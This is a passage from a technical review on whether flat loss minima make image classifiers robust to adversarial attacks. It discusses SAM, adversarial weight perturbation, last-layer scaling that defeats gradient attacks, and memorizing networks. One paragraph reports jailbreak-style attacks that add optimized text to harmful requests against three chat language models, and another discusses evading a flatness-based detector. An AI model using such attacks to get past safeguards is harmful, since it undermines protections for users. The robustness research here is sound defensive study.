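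The strong correlations are with robust loss, which can fall without much change in robust error. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, while an overfitted network under attack can reach about 4. Reducing that loss from 4 to 3 mostly makes wrong answers less confident. For example, label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, reduced the robust loss during overfitting but lowered the final robust error only from 62.8% to 61.2%.

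### Reading the table of methods

Stutz and colleagues list 19 methods. These eleven show the main patterns:

| Method | Robust test error, end of training | Robust training error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust test error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabeled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment (varied image distortions) | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |
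| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| Label noise | 56.2% | 30.0% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Weight clipping | 56.5% | 39.0% | 0.41 | 4.57 | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 10.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0% |
| SiLU (a smoother rectifier) | 60.0% | 5.6% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
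| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Baseline | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |

Entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find flat minima, has the lowest average-case sharpness of all 19 but ranks tenth in robust error, at 58.6%. Training with extra unlabeled images gives a slightly sharper minimum (0.32 against 0.28) but a robust error of 48.9%. Something other than flatness accounts for the difference of nearly ten points between these two flat networks, and the extra images are an obvious candidate.

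Sharp networks vary much less in robustness. Every network with average-case sharpness above 1 had a robust error of at least 59.8%, and every network with a robust error below 57% had a sharpness of 0.57 or less. Stutz and colleagues therefore conclude that a method needs "at least 'some' flatness" to succeed, and call flatness a necessity for better robust generalization. However, the absence of sharp, robust networks from their sample does not prove that such networks cannot exist. The pattern is also less clear for worst-case sharpness. Weight clipping, which caps the size of individual weights, is in the most robust third of methods, but its worst-case sharpness of 4.57 is close to the average of 4.67 for the least robust third.

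The correlation may be so strong because the sharp networks fitted the attacked training images most closely, as also happens in robust overfitting. In the column for robust training error, all nine methods with at least 30% error have an average-case sharpness of 0.50 or less, while all ten with lower error have a sharpness of 0.57 or more.

The early-stopping column supports the same conclusion. Over the 19 rows, average-case sharpness at the end of training has a correlation of 0.66 with final robust error, −0.02 with the robust error of the early-stopped networks, and 0.77 with the difference between the two errors. A method's final sharpness therefore indicates how much robustness the network lost through overfitting, but is almost unrelated to how robust it was at its best. These correlations use only the final sharpness, however, and Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping consistently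 gave flatter networks as well as more robust ones.

A correlation of this kind can make sharpness a useful warning sign of overfitting, but it can't show that flattening the surface would make a network more robust, because anything that limits how closely the network fits the attacked training images could change both sharpness and robustness. Stutz and colleagues also varied settings within a method, such as the strength of weight decay, and again found that flatter networks were more robust. But stronger weight decay also limits the fit, so that comparison has the same weakness. Entropy-SGD, which targets flatness, improved on the baseline by about four points, but it also raised robust training error from 10.7% to 46.1%, so it doesn't settle the question either.

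### Adversarial weight perturbation

A more direct test is to flatten the robust loss on purpose. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, did this with a method that amounts to SAM on attacked images. It solves

min over w of max over v of R(w + v), with each layer's change limited to γ times that layer's length

For each batch, the method attacks the images and then makes a SAM update on the attacked images. The attack already takes ten gradient computations, so SAM's uphill step adds only about 8% to the training time.

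Wu and colleagues report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus robust error. With a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weight perturbation raised it from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end of training, but only from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best epoch. Most of the gain at the end of training thus came from preventing robust overfitting. For a larger WideResNet tested with AutoAttack, weight perturbation raised robust accuracy at the best epoch from 52.6% to 54.0%. The gain was larger when it was added to TRADES (53.1% to 56.2%) and smaller when it was added to a method that already used extra unlabeled images (59.5% to 60.1%).

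The remaining gain of one to three points matters because other regularizers did not produce it. Wu and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation, mixup and cutout, but none of these beat early stopping. Most of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tested had not beaten it either. So weight perturbation has an effect that generic regularization lacks, and flattening the robust loss is a reasonable explanation.

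But greater flatness did not reliably bring greater robustness in the same experiments:

- Among five adversarial training methods, plain training with early stopping had the flattest surface but not the highest robust accuracy. It stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%.
- Raising γ to 0.02 produced the flattest surface of the settings they tried, and lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.
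- Random weight noise as large as the weights themselves flattened the surface about as much as adversarial perturbation with γ = 0.005. Robust accuracy fell, because noise that large made the network hard to train.

Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. A narrow gap is useful only if robust accuracy on the training images stays high.

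In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) sorted attacked training images by loss and perturbed the weights against only some of them. Using just the low-loss images, which the network had already learned to handle, was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using the high-loss images did not prevent it and made robustness worse. They concluded that robustness to weight changes does not itself bring adversarial robustness, and that weight perturbation works mainly by stopping the network from memorizing easy attacked images.

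They then built a version that perturbs the weights only against images below a loss threshold. Its best robust accuracy under PGD was 58.6%, compared with 55.5% for the original method and 52.3% for plain adversarial training. On a WideResNet, the new version beat the original by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective. Their sceptical conclusion is somewhat too strong, since even the original method improved robust accuracy at the best epoch by about three points. Still, the results fit poorly with a simple rule that networks are more robust if they tolerate more weight noise.

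Weight perturbation trains a network against the worst change to its weights, but in the table by Stutz and colleagues, seven other methods had lower worst-case sharpness. Label noise, for example, had a value of 0.93, compared with 2.68 for weight perturbation.

### SAM without adversarial examples

If flatness in the weights protects against changed inputs, then training with SAM on clean images should give some protection. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ten-step PGD attack with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, smaller than the usual 8/255.

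| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 1/255 | Accuracy under attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5% | 48.9% | 10.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, total change up to 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 per pixel | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

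SAM improves robustness, and clean accuracy does not explain the gain. At ρ = 0.4, clean accuracy is almost the same as with standard training, but accuracy under the weaker attack is 16.5 points higher. At twice the attack budget, the gain shrinks to 6.7 points and the network still misclassifies more than 80% of images.

Wei and colleagues propose SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall. The fifth row of the table weakens that case. It shows a network trained adversarially with very small changes to the images, where the combined length of the change over all pixels is at most 16/255. Its clean accuracy was a tenth of a point lower than with standard training, and it was four times as accurate as the best SAM network at 2/255. SAM's clearest remaining advantage is that it needs less computation, since it doubles the number of gradient computations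 while ten-step adversarial training multiplies it about tenfold.

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison using AutoAttack and another small budget, a combined change of up to 32/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 31.7% with SGD, 51.8% with SAM at ρ = 0.4, and 79.5% to 84.8% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it was 11.4%, 25.4% and 52.4% to 57.5%, respectively. The paper opens by comparing SAM's 25.4% with 3.4% for a network trained with Adam, a different optimizer. This makes SAM's contribution look larger than the comparison with SGD does.

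The effect also varied with the architecture. SAM added 11.9 points on the PreAct ResNet-18 but 2.4 on a WideResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. On a film-review classifier, SAM cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1%. On corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, however, Zhang and colleagues report lower accuracy for SAM (32.6%) than for SGD (34.9%).

### Flatness, features or smoother outputs

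Both groups explain SAM's effect with the idea the previous section started from, that a change to the input of a linear layer can be traded for a change to its weights. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective as though each example had its own worst weight change, which would make SAM closely parallel to adversarial training, but the SAM algorithm uses one weight change for the whole batch. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* extends the idea from one layer to a whole network, but its theorem also pairs each changed image with its own weight change.

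Wei and colleagues also offer a small model in which SAM makes a classifier rely on sturdier features. The label is +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p, and a small attack can't flip it. Another d features are weak: each has an average of η times the label, plus noise with a variance of 1, and an attacker can shift each by ε. With the weights on the weak features fixed at 1, the best weight on the reliable one is

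w* = log(p/(1 − p)) / 2η under standard training

w* · η/(η − ε) under adversarial training

w* · (1 + 2ρ²/3) under SAM with a small radius ρ, according to the paper

The last formula is wrong because the proof uses a factor of exp(−w²) where it should use exp(−w²/2d), since the sum of the d weak features has a variance of d. With the correct factor, SAM's weight is w*(1 + ρ²/3d). For p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and d = 100, standard training gives a weight of 11.0, and adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles it to 22.0. For SAM with a radius of 1, the published formula gives 18.3, but the corrected one gives 11.02. SAM still raises the weight, as adversarial training does, but in this model the increase is far too small to account for the gains in the experiments. The derivation also perturbs only the weight on the reliable feature, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model does not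 carry over directly to deep networks.

More recent evidence goes against the idea that SAM learns more robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that add genuine features of another class from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of the network. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with SAM had markedly fewer bugs than one trained with SGD. But the smallest change to an image that added another class's features was about the same size for both networks, and much smaller than for adversarially trained networks. This would explain why SAM helps most against the weakest attacks, since an attacker allowed slightly larger changes could use the features instead.

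It is also uncertain how well SAM minimizes sharpness. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) point out that SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, which need not lower the highest loss nearby. Their alternative, XSAM, searches for the direction of that highest loss and moves away from it. It reached flatter minima than SAM and raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 80.9% to 81.2%. If flatness makes SAM networks harder to attack, XSAM networks should be even harder to attack. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists. The proof concerns convex problems, whose loss surfaces are much simpler than a neural network's, but it means that training with SAM does not guarantee flatness. The experiments by Wei and colleagues therefore show that robustness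 rises with the training setting ρ, but they don't establish that flatness is the cause, because a larger radius may change other things along with sharpness.

One of those things could be the steepness of the network's outputs. Jacobson and colleagues cite Baek and colleagues (2024), who attribute SAM's tolerance of wrong training labels to its effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the outputs. Wrong labels and attacks are different problems, but gentler slopes could help with both. The first-layer inequality in the previous section relates the outputs' slopes in the weights to their slopes in the input, though under cross-entropy low sharpness alone does not make either gentle. SAM could therefore make a network harder to attack by reducing the slopes of its outputs, with the flatter loss surface as a side effect.

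## Why a network at a flat minimum can still be fooled

Whatever explains SAM's gains, flatness as usually measured is not sufficient for robustness, because one can make a trained network much flatter without changing any of its predictions.

### Scaling the last layer

The last layer turns the features h into one logit per class, z = Wh + b. Multiplying both W and the bias b by a positive number α multiplies every logit by α. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network predicts the same class for every input. Its accuracy stays the same, and every altered image that fooled it before still does.

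The curvature does change. Suppose the top logit for some image leads all the others by at least Δ. Scaling stretches that lead to αΔ, which leaves each other class a probability of at most e^(−αΔ). With k classes, the doubt factor Σ p_j(1 − p_j) is then at most 2(k − 1)e^(−αΔ). Relative flatness multiplies this factor by the squared size of the weights, which grows only as α², so

κ ≤ 2(k − 1)e^(−αΔ) · α²‖W‖²‖h‖²

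For large α the exponential wins, and κ goes to zero.

In the earlier three-class example, doubling the last layer moves the confident image's logits from (6, 0, 0) to (12, 0, 0) and lowers its κ from 1.06 to 0.011. Doubling again lowers κ to about 0.0000003. For the image halfway between two classes, the doubt factor stays near 0.5 while the weights grow, so the first doubling raises κ from 54.8 to 216. Scaling up the last layer therefore flattens the loss wherever the network is confident and sharpens it at the decision boundary, where few training images lie.

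If the network classifies every training example correctly, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the whole network's Hessian go to zero too. The training loss and its gradient also go to zero, so the flatter network fits its data better. Walter and colleagues state the result for any sharpness score that grows no faster than a polynomial in the weights and the Hessian. That condition is too weak as printed, since a score that always equals 1 meets it and never falls. The proof works if the condition also requires the score to shrink with some power of the Hessian.

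Worst-case sharpness measured at a fixed radius, however, can eventually grow with scaling. This happens if some change to the earlier layers within that radius makes the network misclassify a training example, because scaling magnifies the loss from that mistake.

### A flat basin with a steep edge

Scaling is also convenient for experiments because it changes the curvature of a trained network without changing its decisions. Walter and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They used a deliberately weak attack of 25 steps, each moving the image by 0.001, for a total of at most 0.025. The unscaled ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under this attack, compared with about 93% of clean images.

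Walter and colleagues then followed the loss along the attack paths. With a factor of 0.5, the loss of a typical image rose steadily from the first step. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply. They use "basin" for the flat stretch around an image and "take-off point" for the place where the loss starts to climb.

A made-up case with two classes shows where the edge of the basin must be. Suppose each step of an attack cuts the correct class's lead by 0.1, from 2 at the start to −0.5 after 25 steps. With a scaling factor s, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s × lead)).

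| Step | Lead before scaling | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 10 | Loss, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 19 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.313 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 21 | −0.1 | 0.744 | 1.313 | 5.007 |
| 25 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 5.007 | 25.000 |

All three networks switch to the wrong class just after step 20. Scaling widens the basin until its edge reaches the decision boundary, but can't widen it past that point.

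Scaling made these networks more robust under the loss-based definition behind the robustness radius, since the loss increases in the ResNet-18 experiment shrank towards zero for most images as the factor grew. But it helped no image under the ordinary definition, which requires the predicted label to stay the same. For the few images whose predicted label the attack changed, a larger factor made the loss much higher.

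Basin width also varied from image to image. In the unscaled networks, images with lower sharpness had wider basins, though the relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100. Flatness at an image is therefore some guide to how far the loss stays low within one network, but it is much less useful for comparing networks. Walter and colleagues repeated the test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with an attack that reached twenty times as far. They report basins about twenty times as wide, yet the trace of the Hessian was about 1.0, against 0.6 for the ordinary network, so the much more robust network looks slightly worse by curvature alone. They attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

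Flattening can make a vulnerable network pass a robustness test. Under a standard ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the unscaled ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0%. Multiplying its last layer by 100 raised the measured robust accuracy to 93%, the same as its clean accuracy. But the adversarial examples that Walter and colleagues made for the unscaled network still fooled the scaled networks every time.

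The attack failed because the gradient it follows was rounded to zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is proportional to the probabilities of the wrong classes. If the correct logit leads by 5 before scaling, those probabilities are around e^(−500) afterwards, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Higher accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence that a flatter network is more robust. The SAM results that Zhang and colleagues obtained with AutoAttack are less open to this doubt, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients.

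### Past the decision boundary

A stronger attack continues past the edge of the basin. Walter and colleagues measured relative flatness at every step of a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Sharpness first rose, then fell to almost zero, while the loss kept climbing until it levelled off. By the end, the network was confidently wrong in a region of very low curvature. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, is named after this region.

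On CIFAR-10, sharpness began to fall around the third step of the attack in all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already had fairly high sharpness, but the attack still ended in a flat region. A single-step attack such as FGSM often stops while sharpness is high, so someone who used only FGSM could conclude that adversarial examples lie in sharp regions.

The doubt factor, which ignores the correct label, accounts for the whole path. In the three-class example, suppose an attack rotates the features from the first class's direction to the second's:

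| Features | Probability of the correct class | Loss | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 99.5% | 0.005 | 1.06 |
| (1.41, 1.41, 0) | 49.6% | 0.70 | 54.8 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0.25% | 6.0 | 1.06 |

The first and last rows have exactly the same sharpness. No threshold on κ could tell the right answer from the wrong one.

Gradients nearly vanish in these regions, as Walter and colleagues write, if the loss uses the label the network predicts. If it uses the correct label, the curvature still vanishes but the slope is close to its maximum, so the loss surface is steep and straight. In the last row of the table, a weight change of length 0.1 in the last layer can raise the loss by 0.28, compared with 0.0014 in the first row. Sharpness measured as the rise in loss would differ by a factor of about 200 between two points with the same Hessian trace.

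Adversarial training moves the flat region where the network is wrong further from the image but doesn't remove it. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, then ran a 20-step attack with a budget of 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in the attack for networks trained with larger budgets, and it stayed high to the end for those trained with more than 5/255. A 50-step attack with a budget of 24/255 reached flat regions for those networks too.

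Walter and colleagues found that the pattern was weaker in three language models from 2023, which they attacked by adding optimized text to harmful requests. Average sharpness rose and then slowly fell in Vicuna-7B, did so less clearly in Guanaco-7B, and stayed fairly high in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers suspect that text attacks are too weak to get far past the boundary.

If adversarial examples are unusually flat, a defender might use that to detect them. In a preliminary test on one WideResNet, a single threshold on relative flatness separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. The test did not include an attacker who knew about the threshold. Such an attacker could try stopping the attack earlier, at a point where the network misclassifies the image but the sharpness looks normal.

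### Flattest minima that memorize

The scaling argument relies on cross-entropy, whose curvature shrinks as the network's confidence grows. It doesn't apply to squared error, which penalizes overshooting the target as much as undershooting it. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that networks at the flattest possible minima of a squared-error loss can still fail on almost all new data.

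In a problem studied by Wen and colleagues, each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of rectifiers with biases, and they measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They proved that one of the flattest networks that fit the training data memorizes it. This network has a separate hidden unit for each training input, which switches on for that input and no other. It outputs 0 for every input it wasn't trained on, which counts as an error. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it is wrong on more than 99.9999% of all possible inputs.

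A second network, with four hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers, has the same trace and is right on every input. The trace doesn't distinguish the two networks because, when the fit is exact, it depends only on how steeply the output at each training input changes with the weights. Each active unit behaves much like the two-weight network, whose trace is lowest when the weights on either side of the rectifier balance. Balancing them brings both networks to the lowest possible value, 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. The trace is the same whether a unit is active on one example or a quarter of them.

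Wen and colleagues studied generalization, but their construction also shows that a network at a flat minimum can be fooled. A free parameter τ sets how narrowly each hidden unit of the memorizing network responds. Moving a training input by a distance τ in the right direction switches its unit off, and the output drops from the correct answer to 0. With τ = 0.01, this shift is about 0.2% of the input's length, while the four-unit network keeps the correct sign under any shift shorter than 0.71. Reducing τ makes the memorizing network arbitrarily fragile without changing the trace. Its training loss is still zero, and no network that fits the data has a lower trace.

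This counterexample applies to the trace, but not to every measure. The first-layer weights grow as 1/τ, so relative flatness computed in the first layer becomes very large for the fragile network. Relative flatness computed in the last layer, where Walter and colleagues measure it, does not change with τ.

Whether the flattest networks generalize depends on the architecture. Wen and colleagues proved that all the flattest networks without biases generalize, given a number of training examples only slightly more than proportional to d. They then trained networks using SAM with one example per batch, on 100 examples with d = 30. Without biases, the network generalized perfectly. With biases, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but generalized much worse. In a third architecture, which rescales the hidden activations to a fixed length, some of the flattest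 networks memorize too, but SAM found one that generalized almost perfectly.

In two of these architectures, SAM could have reached either a good or a bad network at the lowest possible sharpness. It reached a bad one in the first architecture and a good one in the second. Flatness can't explain the difference, because both kinds of network are equally flat.

With cross-entropy, a network that memorizes its training labels can sit at an even flatter minimum. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) studied networks with a single number as input and two classes. For n evenly spaced training points with any labels, including random ones, they constructed a network that fits every label with a logit of size γ. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which goes to zero as γ grows. In their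 experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at such solutions, especially with more data. They also proved that flatness limits how much the network's output can bend between inputs where it remains uncertain, although the limit loosens exponentially as the network becomes more confident.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* gives an even simpler example, with a convex loss. There are more than 2ⁿ weights for n training examples, and, setting aside a few weights, each example penalizes a random half of the rest. With so many weights, there is a good chance that at least one goes unpenalized in training. A model can then make that weight large without raising the training loss, but about half of all new examples will penalize it. The training loss is exactly zero throughout a ball around this bad solution, while a sharp minimum of the same loss does as well as possible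 on new data. The example needs an exponential number of weights and is little evidence about typical networks, but it rules out a general theorem that flat minima generalize.

### Flatness with a bound on the features

These counterexamples are consistent with a correlation between flatness and robustness in trained networks, and flatness might still help in combination with something else. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local robustness around the points where it is measured, but not global robustness. Their bound also relies on C, the limit on how fast the features change.

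Opazo's repaired version of that bound makes it possible to check how much flatness contributes. For a loss tolerance ε, it certifies a radius in feature space of

2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2))

where g is again the example's gradient in the features and D the largest distance between two rows of W. Dividing by C gives a radius for the image. Scaling the last layer by α multiplies D by α, so for a confident image the certified radius shrinks roughly as 1/α. In the three-class example with a tolerance of 0.1, it falls from 0.207 to 0.105 and then 0.053 over two doublings, while κ falls by a factor of several million. The actual distance to the nearest decision boundary is 1.41 throughout.

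Certifying the label instead of the loss doesn't require curvature. When the features move by one unit, the gap between two logits can close by at most the distance between their rows of W. The label is therefore safe for any feature change shorter than the lead divided by that distance, using the rival class that makes this fraction smallest. In the example this gives 6/4.24 = 1.41, which is exactly right, and scaling cancels out of the fraction. As before, dividing by C gives a radius for the image.

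Flatness thus adds little once the lead and C are known, but it can serve as a proxy for the lead. It works reasonably well within a single network, where the scale is the same for every image, which would explain why flatter images had wider basins. It is a poor proxy when comparing networks whose last layers differ in scale. C remains difficult to obtain, since computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Walter and colleagues note.

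They also recommend measuring the feature extractor and the classifier separately, because a confident classifier can hide a sensitive extractor. Moving the measurement to an earlier layer does not separate the two. When Walter and colleagues computed relative flatness in four earlier layers of a WideResNet, sharpness rose and fell during an attack just as it had in the last layer. Their recursion predicts this, since it carries the doubt factor back to earlier layers. To measure the extractor usefully, one would have to remove the effect of the classifier's confidence, for example by normalizing the logits, or measure directly how fast the features change. The sharpness of the robust loss, which Stutz and colleagues found to track robustness, is harder to lower by scaling, because the loss on a successfully attacked image grows with α instead of vanishing.

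## Whether a robust network must lie at a flat minimum

A flat minimum doesn't make a network robust, but a robust network might still have to be at one. A small change to the weights often has the same effect on each training image as some small change to that image. A robust network withstands all of these image changes, so it should withstand the change to the weights too.

### A theorem about augmented training

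*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* turns this idea into a theorem by treating the network as linear around its current weights and inputs. A weight change Δ then shifts the outputs by J_w Δ, and an input change δ shifts them by J_x δ, where J_w and J_x are matrices of slopes. Setting the two equal shows how far each image would have to move to match Δ. If the loss is zero at every input within a distance γ of a training image, it must also stay zero under any weight change no longer than

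γ · σ_x / σ_w

Here σ_w is the fastest rate at which the outputs change with the weights, and σ_x is the slowest rate at which they change with the input, for the worst training image.

The argument's weak point is its dependence on σ_x. A network can be robust because its outputs respond very little to the input, but this makes σ_x small and shrinks the region that the theorem guarantees to be flat. With squared error, the assumptions contradict each other. Zero loss throughout a ball around an image means the output is constant there, so J_x is zero, but the proof needs J_x to have full rank. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, so it can't satisfy the zero-loss assumption. The argument works better for a loss that is zero whenever the right answer outscores the others by some margin.

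According to a second theorem, augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, leads to flatter minima. The theorem compares the sharpest network that fits the augmented images perfectly with the sharpest one that fits the originals perfectly. The latter can be arbitrarily sharp, because it may be correct only on the exact training images. This comparison does not determine which of the many possible networks training will find.

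The same study also measured sharpness and robustness in WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation. In all the columns below, lower is better:

| Augmentation | Sensitivity to weight noise | Mean loss under weight noise | Worst-case sharpness | Error on corrupted images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166.7 | 1.01 | 10.3 | 30.5% | 77.7% |
| AugMix | 116.7 | 0.52 | 7.4 | 15.2% | 70.7% |
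| RandAugment | 113.7 | 0.46 | 7.3 | 19.7% | 76.3% |
| PixMix | 105.3 | 0.37 | 9.2 | 10.6% | 65.2% |
| DeepAug | 66.9 | 0.71 | 11.1 | 31.9% | 91.1% |
| StyleAug | 122.8 | 1.14 | 19.8 | 30.5% | 91.1% |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter minima than the baseline by all three measures and made fewer errors on corrupted images. By the worst-case measure, no network is both sharper than the baseline and clearly more robust, which is what we would expect if robustness required a flat minimum. But the measures give different results for DeepAug, which is by far the flattest in the first column and makes the most errors on corrupted images. Across the six rows, the rank correlation with corruption error is 0.09 for the first measure, 0.71 for the second and 0.60 for the third.

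Augmentation also trains the network on distorted images, which could improve corruption robustness regardless of its effect on the loss surface. The link between flatness and robustness to attacks is less consistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix again led to flatter minima, but error under a similar attack rose from 57.9% to between 58.9% and 63.6%.

### Weight averaging and shifted data

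Cha and colleagues (2021) made a similar case for shifted data with SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over many training steps. They argued that it helps networks generalize to new domains, such as from photographs to sketches, because it finds flatter minima. Their theory bounds the error in the new domain by the sum of three terms:

- the highest training loss within a chosen radius of the weights
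- half of a measure of how much the two domains differ
- a penalty that grows with the number of weights

Flatness keeps the first term low, but it can't reduce the difference between the domains. The penalty can also be larger than any possible error rate, which is at most 1. With a million weights and 50,000 training images, it exceeds 3 even if the radius is half the width of the whole weight space.

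An upper bound on error can't show that a robust network must lie at a flat minimum, because a sharp network with a high bound may still have a low error. Better accuracy after weight averaging doesn't show this either, since averaging can help without flattening the loss surface, as it did in the adversarial experiments by Stutz and colleagues.

### Training a network away from flatness

A more direct test is to prevent a network from becoming flat, which Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) did for ordinary generalization in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They started from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and begins to generalize only much later. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness κ stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply around when the network began to generalize.

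To find out whether the drop mattered, they rewarded sharpness by subtracting a multiple of κ from the training loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way for 200 epochs, then removed the reward and trained for another 200. κ was 2,210 just before the removal and 1.9 by the end. Validation accuracy rose steeply after the removal. When they kept the reward throughout, accuracy ended at around 60% instead of 78%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it ended at around 38% instead of 43%.

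However, the reward may have lowered accuracy simply by stopping the network from fitting its training data. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues capped the norm of the last layer's weights at 50 and rescaled every feature vector to length 1. With ten classes, the doubt factor in κ can't exceed 0.9, so κ can't exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. A value of 2,210 requires nearly uniform probabilities. If the other nine classes share the remainder equally, the leading class gets only 22%. The regularizer softens the probabilities before computing κ, but undoing this would raise the leading class's share only to about 42%. A network whose leading probability is this low on its own training images is not at a sharp minimum of the ordinary training loss.

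In the same paper, Han and colleagues also suppressed neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather at a single point. A regularizer with a coefficient of 0.001 prevented the collapse without lowering accuracy, which is good evidence that the collapse isn't necessary. With a coefficient of 0.01, validation accuracy stayed below 60% and training broke down. A strong enough regularizer can therefore ruin a network even when it suppresses a property the network doesn't need, so it is hard to infer from the damage that a property is necessary.

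The recovery also has more than one possible cause, because Han and colleagues stopped rescaling the features and applied standard regularization when they removed the reward for sharpness.

### Equivalent networks, different training steps

Opazo objects that the regularizer can push two networks with identical predictions in different directions. Han and colleagues used the simpler formula for κ, which for features of length 1 is ‖W‖² times the doubt factor. Raising this product pushes the weights to be larger and the predictions to be less certain. The push towards uncertainty is proportional to ‖W‖². Adding the same vector to every row of W changes ‖W‖² but no prediction, so equivalent networks can get the two pushes in different proportions. With three or more classes, adjusting the regularizer's strength can't generally fix this, because it scales both pushes together.

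Opazo tested the objection on 45 pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair started with the same predictions and trained on the same batch, but one had a shifted last layer that made its κ 100 times as large. After a single step with the regularizer, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs:

- In ten pairs of small networks trained on modular subtraction, the largest difference in any predicted probability was between 0.50 and 0.98. The two networks in a pair gave different answers to 15% to 21% of the inputs.
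- In ten pairs of classifiers on fixed CIFAR-10 features, the largest difference was between 0.18 and 0.24.
- In five pairs of complete ResNet-18s, it was at least 0.99.

When Opazo subtracted the average row before computing κ, the predictions of the paired image networks changed by no more than 10⁻¹³. A factor of 100 is deliberately extreme, since the shift in ordinary ResNets inflates κ by only about 10%. The tests show that the regularizer acts on more than the network's predictions, but they don't show that this caused the results Han and colleagues reported.

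Longer runs on CIFAR-10 partly reproduced those results. Five regularized networks trailed their controls by an average of 10.6 percentage points before Opazo removed the regularizer, and gained 11.9 points after the removal and a scheduled change to the optimizer. The evidence that generalization came after memorization was weaker. Opazo required a network to memorize the training set and still trail its control by at least ten points, and none of the five did both. Three memorized the training set but trailed by less than ten points, and the other two trailed by enough but had not memorized it. One of three runs with the code that Han and colleagues released met both conditions.

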